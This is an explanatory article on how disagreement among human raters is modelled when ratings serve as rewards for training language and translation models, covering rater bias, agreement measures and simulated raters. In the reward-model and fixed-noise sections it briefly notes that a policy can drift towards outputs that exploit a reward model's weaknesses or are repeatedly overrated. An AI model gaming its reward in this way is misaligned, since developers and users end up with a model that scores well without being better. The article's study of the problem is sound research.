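# Noise in human ratings used as rewards: how rater variance is modelled and what it does to learning from feedback

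## Ratings as rewards: the ideas needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. A training algorithm treats each rating as a reward, making well-rated outputs more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Developers use the method for chatbots, summarisers and translation systems, where people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. But people disagree in their ratings. One reader might give a system's English translation of a German sentence 30 out of 100 and another might give it 70, with only one of those ratings used in training.

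Raters commonly disagree by that much. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) examined crowd ratings of machine translations and found that a translation with an average rating of 50 could easily receive any rating between 20 and 80.

### The learning loop

Each round of training begins with a prompt, here the German sentence. The model samples one of many possible outputs, a person rates it, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters before the next prompt. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only what the chosen machine paid.

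A reader who gives a translation 30 does not mark the wrong words or supply a better version, so the algorithm can find improvements only by trying other outputs and seeing how they score. For a sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues count about 10^94 possible outputs, and the system gets to test one of them. Developers accept such limited feedback because it is easy to collect. A bilingual reader can score a translation much faster than write one, and a website can collect star ratings from its users for free. Those users will not work through a list of alternatives. They judge the one translation on the screen, as Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) point out in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

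The usual way to turn a rating into an adjustment is a policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over outputs. For each sampled output, the algorithm works out which small change in the parameters would make that output more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, builds the update from two factors. For an output y sampled in response to a prompt x, it is

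change in parameters ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the rating and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. The remaining term, b, is the baseline: a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the rating and chooses without looking at the sampled output. The average rating of other outputs for the same prompt will do.

With a baseline of 50, the reader who gives 70 contributes +20, which raises the translation's probability, and the reader who gives 30 contributes −20, which lowers it by the same amount. Without a baseline, both ratings would raise it, and the model would improve only because better outputs get larger increases. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline of this kind leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less erratic.

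### The expected rating and the error around it

Since the two readers disagree, neither number can be the target by itself. What developers usually want training to raise is the expected rating, the average rating an output would get from the whole pool of raters. Nobody observes it directly. Any single rating is

observed rating = expected rating + error

so if the translation's expected rating is 50, the errors of the two readers are −20 and +20. Rating noise is the scatter of such errors for one fixed output. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace labelling errors to ambiguous items, lasting differences between annotators and passing states such as fatigue.

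Calling disagreement among raters "noise" assumes that the target is the average over the pool, which is a choice. An expected rating of 50 can mean that everybody finds a translation middling, or that half the readers like it and the other half cannot stand it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, ask whether the target should be an average, a value for one subgroup or a value for each person.

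**Random scatter** averages out over repeated ratings. Suppose five readers rate the translation 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70. The mean is 50, although four of the five gave a different score. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 2.

**Systematic error** is the difference between the expected rating and the quality one cares about. If every rater in the pool takes off 15 points, two translations that deserve 60 and 40 will average 45 and 25, however many raters are added. This constant shift does little damage, because the 20-point gap remains and subtracting the baseline removes the shift. A shift that depends on the output is worse. If readers who know no German add 25 points for fluent English, a smooth mistranslation that deserves 40 will average 65 and score higher than a clumsy but accurate version that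 deserves 60.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, use a common model in which a rating is the sum of the true reward, the rater's bias and noise that averages to zero. If the bias reverses the order of two outputs, as in the fluency example, more ratings cannot identify the better one. They also give an example of a milder bias, in which the average rating is the square of the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs with true rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 then get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, while outputs with true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 get 0.04 and 0.01. The order stays the same, but the gap between the two poor outputs shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, which makes learning harder for a model that still produces mostly poor outputs.

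Whether one person's harshness counts as scatter or as systematic error depends on who else is rating. If each output goes to someone drawn at random from a mixed pool, harshness adds to the scatter around the pool's average. If one harsh person rates everything, it is a systematic error, because that person's average replaces the pool's. Mixed pools also make scores harder to compare, since a 50 is a good score from a rater who averages 40 and a poor one from a rater who averages 60. The human ratings released with *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) come with a caution that raw values from different raters may not be comparable. Kreutzer and colleagues address this by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which removes differences between raters but not a bias they all share.

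**Coarse scales** add rounding error. On a scale with steps of 20 points, impressions of 52 and 58 both become 60, which hides a real difference. Impressions of 49 and 51 become 40 and 60, which makes a trivial difference look large. A perfectly steady rater would repeat the same rounding error every time. Some scatter helps when ratings are averaged. If readers' impressions vary widely around 52, some round to 40 and others to 60 or 80, and the average lands near 52.

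### Three quantities called variance

Researchers use "variance" for three different things, and high variance helps training in only one of these senses.

Suppose a model responds to one prompt with four translations, each equally likely, whose expected ratings are 44, 48, 52 and 56. Ratings of any one translation have a standard deviation of 20, so the rating noise has a variance of 400. The signal spread, meaning the differences between expected ratings that the model can learn from, has a variance of only 20. If one translation is sampled at random and rated by one person, the reward has a variance of 420, nearly all of it noise. A high reward variance therefore doesn't show that the rewards separate the outputs well.

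Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use "reward variance" to mean the spread of scores across the outputs a model currently tends to produce. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. They prove that when this spread is small, training is slow, no matter how accurately the scores rank the outputs. A large spread is therefore desirable, unlike a large scatter from noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes both in one equation by writing each reward as a true utility plus noise, and its argument depends on how the variance of the noise compares with the variance of the utilities.

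The variance of the gradient estimate measures how much the update would vary if one training step were repeated from the same parameters with freshly sampled outputs and fresh ratings. Rating noise adds to this variance, but it would exceed zero even if all raters agreed, because each step uses a small sample of outputs. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with reward variance.

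### Reward models, and noise that does or does not renew itself

Human ratings are slow to collect. Kreutzer and colleagues gathered judgements of 800 translations, whereas ordinary training of a translation system uses millions of sentences. They filled the gap with a reward model, now a standard component, which is trained on human judgements to predict the rating or preference a new output would get. The policy gradient can then use as many predictions as training requires. In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues survey, developers combine the predicted reward with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, since the policy may otherwise drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

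When a new person rates each output, the noise is different each time. A translation with a true score of 50 may get 30 today and 70 the next time the model produces it, and over many rounds the errors cancel. When the rewards come from a stored log or a reward model, the noise is fixed. If the log records 30 for that translation, every pass over the log applies the same error of −20. A reward model may smooth out some of these errors because it learns from ratings of many similar outputs, but any error left in its predictions recurs every time it scores the same output.

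Fixed noise can arise by chance and still affect training much as a systematic error would. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. They call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the question and the answer, and systematic if it is a function of them. A frozen reward model's error is a function of the prompt and the output, so it is systematic by this definition, even if it came from one rater's accidental mistake.

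The definition matters because a policy can learn to produce outputs that are repeatedly overrated, but it cannot make random errors fall in its favour. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, moderate random noise delayed training but had little effect on final performance. Some repeatable false approvals stalled training well short of its usual level, and one drove performance close to zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, though they found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. This evidence concerns automatic verdicts, so its figures do not carry over to people scoring translations out of 100, but the reasoning about which errors a policy can exploit still applies.

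### Scores, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings

The human judgements so far have all been scores, but many systems instead ask a person which of two outputs is better. Noise can reverse the answer. Suppose two translations have expected ratings of 55 and 45, and individual ratings of each vary independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A single pair of ratings will put the weaker translation ahead about 36 per cent of the time. This is the flip rate, the share of labels that are the opposite of what the expected ratings imply.

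In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of comparisons, the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Raters therefore often pick the lower-reward output when the rewards are close, but rarely when they are far apart. A rater's constant harshness cancels out because it lowers both rewards equally. But Ji and colleagues find no provable advantage for comparisons over scores when bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both.

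A yes-or-no rating, such as a thumbs-up, uses the coarsest scale. Raters can err by approving a bad answer or rejecting a good one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines the two error rates in Youden's index, J, which is the chance that a rater approves a good answer minus the chance that they approve a bad one. Raters who approve 80 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones have a J of 0.5. Raters who toss a coin have a J of zero, and their approvals carry no information about which answers are good.

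## Why people rate the same output differently

Chew and colleagues separate the effects of the item, the rater and the occasion with a measurement model that psychologists and survey researchers have long used for unreliable answers. These effects need different remedies, and some errors remain no matter how many ratings are averaged.

### Item, rater and occasion

For rater i, item j and occasion t, the model is

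Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Y is the observed rating and μⱼ is the value the item deserves. The remaining terms are errors. The item's difficulty, βⱼ, affects everyone who rates it. The rater's stable habit, ρᵢ, covers such things as harshness or lack of expertise. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, is variation within one rater between occasions, from fatigue, distraction or hunger. (It is an error here, not a standard deviation.)

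An item can be difficult because the instructions leave the answer open, such as when raters don't know whether style counts towards a translation's score. It can also lack information, such as the context needed to tell what a word in a sentence means. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish these cases in *Data Annotation as Measurement* because better instructions help only with the first. Hesitation is one sign of a hard item. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), disagreement with other annotators was more common among people who went back and forth between two responses at least twice before choosing one.

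Because βⱼ is the same for every rater, it counts as systematic error: it shifts the expected rating but does not by itself make raters disagree. Hard items often do divide raters, and a model of numerical scores can represent this only if the size of the other errors also depends on the item. For categorical labels, Chew and colleagues treat the sum of the terms as a tendency to choose the correct label and convert it into a probability. A hard item lowers the probability that each rater chooses the correct label, which produces mixed labels.

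Variation within one rater is the least studied source of variation in ratings, because few researchers ask the same person twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts on a points scale and later rescored 250 of them. Two annotators' second scores correlated with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68. Either the first round was much noisier or both annotators had come to understand the task in a similar way. The 250 texts included some on which the annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, so people may be more consistent on ordinary texts.

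### Which errors cancel

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate three translations, P, Q and R, and rate them again a week later. The translations deserve 60, 50 and 40. R is fluent but inaccurate, and all three readers overrate it by 15 points. Anna takes 10 points off everything and Carla adds 10. Each rating may also shift 4 points up or down depending on the occasion.

| | P (deserves 60) | Q (deserves 50) | R (deserves 40) |
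|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, first week | 54 | 36 | 45 |
| Anna, second week | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Ben, first week | 56 | 50 | 59 |
| Ben, second week | 64 | 50 | 51 |
| Carla, first week | 70 | 64 | 61 |
| Carla, second week | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| Mean | 60 | 50 | 55 |

In this example, averaging over raters cancels the harshness and the drift exactly. With real readers, both only shrink as more people rate.

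Standardising each reader's scores, the method Kreutzer and colleagues used for translation ratings, removes only the differences in harshness. Anna's mean is 45, Ben's is 55 and Carla's is 65. After subtracting each reader's mean, P gets +9 and +1 from Anna, +1 and +9 from Ben, and +5 twice from Carla. The readers' averages now match, but the drift remains. Dividing by each reader's standard deviation changes only the units here, because all three have the same spread.

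Neither procedure touches the 15 points that everyone adds to R, which averages 55 and beats Q although it deserves 10 points less.

The harm from Anna's harshness depends on who rates what. If she scores all three translations, she lowers their scores equally and the order doesn't change. But if Anna scores P and Carla scores R in the first week, R comes out ahead by 61 to 54. Generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics, makes the same distinction between variance that reorders the things people rate and variance that shifts all scores together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that applies the theory to ratings by language models, warns that consistency between repeated runs of one rating set-up supports conclusions about that set-up only. The same is true of people, since Anna could repeat every score exactly and still disagree with everyone else.

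Raters can also differ over particular outputs. If Anna alone likes literal translations and gives Q an extra 12 points, standardising her ratings will not remove the bonus, because it is not constant across them. Averaging over three raters reduces it to 4 points. Chew and colleagues write this term as δᵢⱼ and add it to the deserved value μⱼ rather than treating it as an error, so each rater has their own true value for each output, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ.

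### Estimates from the VariErr data

Chew and colleagues estimated the parts from VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

The analysis treated the label with the most approvals as correct and any other label as an error. A mixed-effects logistic regression then estimated the variance in the log-odds of an error as 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between trials. An item one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubled the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average raised them by about a third.

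Chew and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they judged annotators by their own standards, counting a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it. The variance between annotators rose to 1.41, and that between items fell almost to zero. A typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own labels. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error than other items by the consensus standard, but 0.68 times the odds by the annotators' own standards, so annotators stood by their labels on items they disagreed about. Part of the ninefold difference follows from the definition of ambiguity, since an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had found more than one label valid.

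These estimates are weak evidence about variation within a rater, because the two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label, not ratings from different days. Both marked the label as right or wrong, and one also took account of the explanation. Four annotators are also too few to estimate reliably how much annotators in general differ, and the variances describe errors in labels rather than the spread of scores.

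### Standard deviation and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of scatter is the standard deviation of the ratings of one item. If N raters give item i the ratings rᵢⱼ, with mean r̄ᵢ, its square is

variance = Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − r̄ᵢ)² / (N − 1)

For the ratings 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70, the squared deviations add up to 850. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 212.5, so the standard deviation is about 14.6 points.

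Researchers more often report an agreement coefficient for a whole dataset. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

On a numerical scale, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same item differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

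Alpha compares rating noise with the differences between items. A low alpha therefore shows that one rating is a poor guide to which of these particular items is better, but the scatter may not be wide in absolute terms. If raters' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points around each expected rating, and four outputs have expected ratings of 44, 48, 52 and 56, alpha is about 0.05. If the same raters score outputs whose expected ratings have a standard deviation of 40 points, alpha is about 0.8. Ratings with a low alpha can still be useful when averaged. With 100 raters per output, the averages for the first four outputs would correlate at about 0.83 with those from another 100 raters.

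The effect is strongest when nearly all items should get the same answer. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating question-answering systems, includes a test in which two annotators agreed on 29 of 30 statements. Cohen's kappa, a related coefficient, was still 0 because one annotator judged every statement supported. Alpha is also 0 for the same data.

Alpha also falls when some raters are consistently harsher than others. For the first-week ratings of Anna, Ben and Carla, observed disagreement is 232 and expected disagreement is 211.5, so alpha is −0.10. Subtracting each rater's mean from their ratings raises alpha to 0.48. Alpha can therefore be negative even when no rater prefers what another dislikes.

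Harvey and colleagues point out that alpha can be high because annotators share a misunderstanding, as the three readers do about R.

### Items that split raters into two camps

The same standard deviation can describe a broad spread of opinion or two opposed groups. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, studied three large collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. One tweet, which mocked Donald Trump on April Fools' Day, received three ratings of 0 (inoffensive) and three of 2 (offensive), so its mean was 1 (perhaps offensive), a rating nobody gave it.

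Six ratings of 1 would have the same mean. To tell divided readers from undecided ones, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The tweet scores 1, the maximum. Ratings of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 score 0.44, and six ratings of 1 score 0. With few raters, one careless rating can raise the index a lot. If four people give a 2 and a fifth carelessly gives a 0, the index reaches 0.4.

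If developers could predict which outputs would divide raters, they could collect more ratings for those. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict each comment's variance from its text alone. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 for toxicity, 0.34 to 0.39 for offensiveness and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech. The models identified comments that provoked no opposition but underestimated the most divisive ones, predicting an index of around 0.4 when the true value was close to 1.

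The predictions probably fall short partly because a variance computed from four or five ratings is a rough estimate, so even a perfect predictor of the true variance would not match it. The hate-speech comments, with about eleven raters each, gave the highest correlations. Disagreement also depends on things that are not in the text, such as the raters' politics, experience and reading of the guidelines.

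### Do experts scatter less than crowd workers?

Hiring specialists is an obvious way to reduce disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

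Agreement was poor throughout. The intraclass correlation, which here measures the share of rating variance that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Pooled over all factors, it was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of the three. Alpha ranged from −0.20 to 0.21. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts (a mean absolute deviation of 0.60 points) than about answers on attention deficit disorder (0.46).

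Those deviations are modest on a five-point scale, where ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have a mean absolute deviation of 0.44. The coefficients are low partly because the answers differed little. A pooled correlation of 0.269 implies that the standard deviation between answers was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the raters' disagreement.

Much of the disagreement also arose because some raters gave higher scores overall. One psychiatrist averaged 4.19, another 3.76 and the strictest 3.64. On boundaries, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest was 1.69 points, and alpha was lowest. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Their evidence is that the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the answers that the lenient one scored 4. But the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all answers, so the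 two were hardly ranking them in opposite orders. Subtracting each rater's mean would remove most of this gap, but it could not recover distinctions between answers that the strict psychiatrist did not make.

The study shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement, but it had no crowd workers, so it does not show that experts disagree as much as a crowd does. No one rated the same answer twice. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered 21 questions about the empathy shown in 200 conversations. Alpha among the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55. The median weighted kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.33.

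The second figure measures how far the crowd's ratings differed from the experts', not how much crowd workers differed among themselves. Part of this difference was systematic. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging several workers' ratings did not close the gap. Where the people who had sought support also rated it, crowd ratings matched theirs better than expert ratings did on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support seekers may both simply have been generous.

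Agreement also depended on the question raters had to answer. The experts agreed well on whether a response explored the other person's experiences (a median kappa of 0.76) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of them (0.29). Experts may well disagree less when they can point to something in the text, but the psychiatrists' ratings suggest that this advantage does not extend to every judgement of quality.

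### When disagreement is a difference of view

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists explained their scores. The lenient one asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help. The strictest wanted every answer to say that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a model cannot know a user's circumstances or culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences are not measurement error, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that no psychiatrist holds. They see averaging as a policy choice that determines which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them.

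*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the term "variation" over "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right. Some evidence suggests that people who differ are often not in doubt. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for one item but chose only one in 83 per cent of responses, so much of the variation lay between people with clear opinions. Some of those opinions may still have been mistakes, and the figure does not show how many.

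Training on one reward requires combining people's ratings in some way, because an update cannot make the same output both more and less likely. Even if each output goes to one randomly chosen rater, with no explicit averaging step, the updates average over the raters as training proceeds. People who label data face the same constraint. Several of those Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for each item for the next stage of the work.

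In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give a reason to prefer the average rating to other aggregates. Where no objective truth exists, they define a classifier's usefulness as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater. They prove that scoring against one rater at a time gives an unbiased estimate of this usefulness, while scoring against a majority vote can distort it. A majority vote gives the same label to a comment that 60 per cent of people find dehumanising and one that 90 per cent do, but the average rating differs between them. Their proofs concern evaluation, not training, but the same logic applies to using the expected rating as a reward. This argument does not answer the objection from Jafari and colleagues, which is partly about whose views the pool of raters contains, because it takes that pool as given.

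Chew and colleagues offer a diagnostic for telling shared difficulty from differences of view. It needs data in which annotators judge one another's labels, as they did in VariErr. A regression splits the chance that a judge approves a label into separate effects:

log-odds of approval = constant + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair

If the variance between items far exceeds the rest, some items are hard for everyone, and it is reasonable to assume a single truth. Developers should then clarify the items and instructions. If most of the variance comes from labellers and pairs, certain people consistently accept each other's reasoning, which suggests lasting differences of interpretation. In that case, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the individual labels instead of merging them into a consensus.

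For VariErr, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between labellers. Chew and colleagues interpret this as pointing towards individual truths. The result is mixed by their own criteria, because the variances for pairs and labellers are both well below the variance for items. The variance between judges, the largest of the four, shows that some judges approved labels more readily than others, which may be leniency like Carla's. The pairs also include annotators judging their own labels, so a tendency to approve one's own work would raise the pair variance even without groups of annotators who think alike. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

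Star ratings and thumbs-ups cannot be tested this way, because users never judge each other's ratings. Developers can still separate the variance between outputs from the variance between raters if several people rate each output and each person rates many outputs. Asking some of those people to rate the same outputs again would show how much of the remaining variance comes from lasting differences in taste and how much comes from people rating differently on different occasions.

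## Simulating raters from crowd-labelled evaluation data

To find out how much rating noise a training algorithm can tolerate, researchers have to run it many times with different amounts of noise. This is expensive with live raters because every run produces new outputs that need new ratings. Researchers also can't precisely control how much live raters disagree. A simulated rater avoids both problems. It is a short program that takes a known score for an output, adds a random error of a chosen size and passes the result to the algorithm in place of a person's rating. Because researchers know the underlying score, they can also tell whether the model improved or merely received lucky ratings.

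Nguyen and colleagues built a simulated rater to test whether human feedback could improve a translation system before paying for a full user study. Their noise experiments covered two language pairs and six noise levels, with five runs of each combination. Each run used roughly 165,000 ratings, so live raters would have had to supply about ten million in total. To keep the simulated errors realistic, they matched the size of the errors to the disagreement among crowd workers who had rated machine translations.

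### How the crowd rated translations

The crowd ratings came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that compares competing systems, and covered 7,200 translated sentences. Several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each sentence. A worker saw a reference translation and one system's output, and judged how well the output expressed the reference's meaning. Both texts were in the same language, so the workers did not need to be bilingual.

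Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, describe how this kind of rating works and why WMT needed it. Until then, WMT's annotators had mostly ranked several translations from best to worst, and their judgements were inconsistent. In 2012 they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.33, and with their own earlier judgements at only 0.41. Graham and colleagues suspected that the form of the question partly caused this inconsistency.

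A slider with 100 positions replaced the ranking. It had no numbers, only marks at the middle and the quarter points. Each screen showed a single translation, so that a better one beside it could not lower its score. Workers could not go back to change earlier answers, and the instructions concealed that the text was machine-translated.

A task consisted of 100 translations, including ten that a program had damaged by deleting words (four words from a sentence of 9 to 15, for instance) and ten exact repeats. At least 40 other screens separated each damaged or repeated translation from its original. A statistical test then checked whether the drop in a worker's score from an original to its damaged version was larger than the difference between their scores for an original and its repeat. If not, Graham and colleagues discarded all of that worker's ratings. The test did not compare workers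 with one another.

Most workers failed the check. Of the 319 who judged the meaning of Spanish-to-English translations, 94 passed, as did 21 of the 45 who judged English-to-Spanish translations. Graham and colleagues paid 90 cents per hundred ratings of meaning, and when they offered a dollar or more, they attracted more workers whose ratings were unusable. At 90 cents per hundred, the ten million ratings in the noise experiments would have cost about $90,000, before replacing any that failed the check. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used a similar check on German-to-English ratings and had a lower pass rate, with 42 of 225 workers passing.

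If WMT had already removed the unreliable workers, a simulator fitted to its data reproduces the noise of the consistent minority, and unfiltered ratings from a website's users would probably vary more. Filtering for consistency still leaves harsh and lenient workers in the data. Graham and colleagues adjusted for them by standardising each worker's scores, but Nguyen and colleagues plotted ratings on the original scale, so differences in harshness probably contribute to the spread.

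The 2015 procedure was also designed to rank whole systems. It collected ratings of many different translations from each system and relied on the errors cancelling in the system's average, but estimating the spread for one translation requires several ratings of that translation. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, developed a separate method for individual translations and concluded that a reliable average needs at least 15 ratings. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many ratings each of their 7,200 translations had.

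### From the scatter to a formula

Nguyen and colleagues treated the average rating of each translation as its true score. They then plotted the standard deviation of the individual ratings against that average. Raters agreed most about very bad and very good translations and least about middling ones, so the plot looked like a tent. A straight line fitted to each side of the tent gives the standard deviation σ for a translation with true score s:

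σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50

σ(s) = −0.67s + 67 otherwise

To simulate a rating, the program draws from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, centred on the true score:

simulated rating = s + √λ × σ(s) × z

where z is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The setting λ multiplies the variance. At λ = 1 the noise matches the fitted lines, and Nguyen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5.

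For a true score of 10, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.64 × 10 − 0.02, or 6.4 points. For 30 it gives 19.2. A score of 50 uses the second line of the formula, which gives −33.5 + 67, or 33.5. The table adds two scores from the upper half of the scale and, for comparison, the largest standard deviation that ratings between 0 and 100 can have.

| True score | Standard deviation, λ = 1 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.2 | Largest possible | Draws outside 0–100, λ = 1 | Mean if clipped, λ = 1 |
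|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 30.0 | 6% | 10.2 |
| 30 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 45.8 | 6% | 30.5 |
| 50 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 14% | 50.0 |
| 70 | 20.1 | 9.0 | 45.8 | 7% | 69.4 |
| 90 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 7% | 89.8 |

Because λ multiplies the variance, the size of a typical error scales with the square root of λ. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so a λ of 0.2 makes typical errors about 45 per cent as large as the fitted ones. When Nguyen and colleagues say that training withstood about 20 per cent of the human variance without loss, the typical errors were therefore nearly half as large as those of real raters. A λ of 5 makes typical errors about 2.2 times as large as the fitted ones.

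In the training experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used BLEU as the true score instead of an average of human ratings. BLEU is an automatic measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. The simulation needs an automatic measure because the model keeps producing translations that nobody has rated, and BLEU can score any output that has a reference. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, so the formula applies to BLEU multiplied by 100.

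This substitution assumes that people disagree as much about a translation with a BLEU score of 38 as about one with an average human rating of 38. The two scales are not equivalent. The fully trained starting models had average BLEU scores of 38 on German and 33 on Chinese, while the Spanish-to-English systems in the evaluation by Graham and colleagues received average human ratings between 43 and 66. A translation that people would rate 60 has a fitted standard deviation of 27, but it might have a BLEU score of 38, in which case the simulation would use 24. The mismatch could matter more for a weak model. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a Chinese system that started with an average BLEU score of 15, where the formula gives a standard deviation of only 9. People may well disagree less about bad translations, but the amount of simulated noise depends on the translations' BLEU scores.

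### How well a bell curve fits a bounded scale

The rating slider runs from 0 to 100, but ratings simulated from a normal distribution can fall outside that range. At a true score of 50, about 14 per cent do, half of them below 0 and half above 100. At lower scores the standard deviation is smaller, but the mean is also closer to 0. Because the fitted line passes almost through the origin, the two shrink nearly in proportion, and about 6 per cent of draws are negative whether the true score is 10 or 30.

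The published formula does not keep ratings between 0 and 100, and a policy gradient can use a rating of −15 or 110 like any other number. A programmer might still want to clip the ratings, replacing negative ones with 0 and those above 100 with 100. Clipping turns part of the random noise into systematic error, so anyone reusing *bandit nmt* (2017), the code that Nguyen and colleagues released, should check whether it does this.

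Suppose a translation's true score is 30. Without clipping, its ratings average 30 because draws below 0 balance draws above 60. Raising the negative draws to 0 lifts the average to 30.5. Clipping at the top of the scale similarly lowers the average of a translation with a true score of 70 by 0.6 points, while one with a true score of 50 keeps its average because the effects at the two ends cancel. These shifts are small at λ = 1 but grow with the noise. At λ = 5, clipping would move the averages from 30 to about 35 and from 70 to about 64. The gap between the two translations would shrink from 40 points to 29, so slower improvement in training would reflect a weaker signal as well as greater noise.

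The limits of the scale also restrict how much people can disagree. For an average of s, the largest possible standard deviation is

√(s × (100 − s))

which requires every rating to be either 0 or 100. The fitted values stay below this limit, at 21 per cent of it for a score of 10 and 67 per cent for a score of 50. Part of the tent shape therefore comes from the scale itself, since a translation cannot average 5 unless nearly everyone rates it low.

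The value at the peak may be too high. The formula gives a standard deviation of 33.5 for a middling translation, but workers who placed the slider uniformly at random would produce only 28.9. Real ratings with a spread of 33.5 would have to cluster towards the ends of the scale, because a single symmetrical hump between 0 and 100 cannot spread so widely. Either workers divide into high and low raters on some middling translations, or the straight lines overstate the disagreement at the point where they meet. The simulated ratings instead fall mostly near the middle. About 63 per cent of them are between 20 and 80, which still roughly fits the range that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

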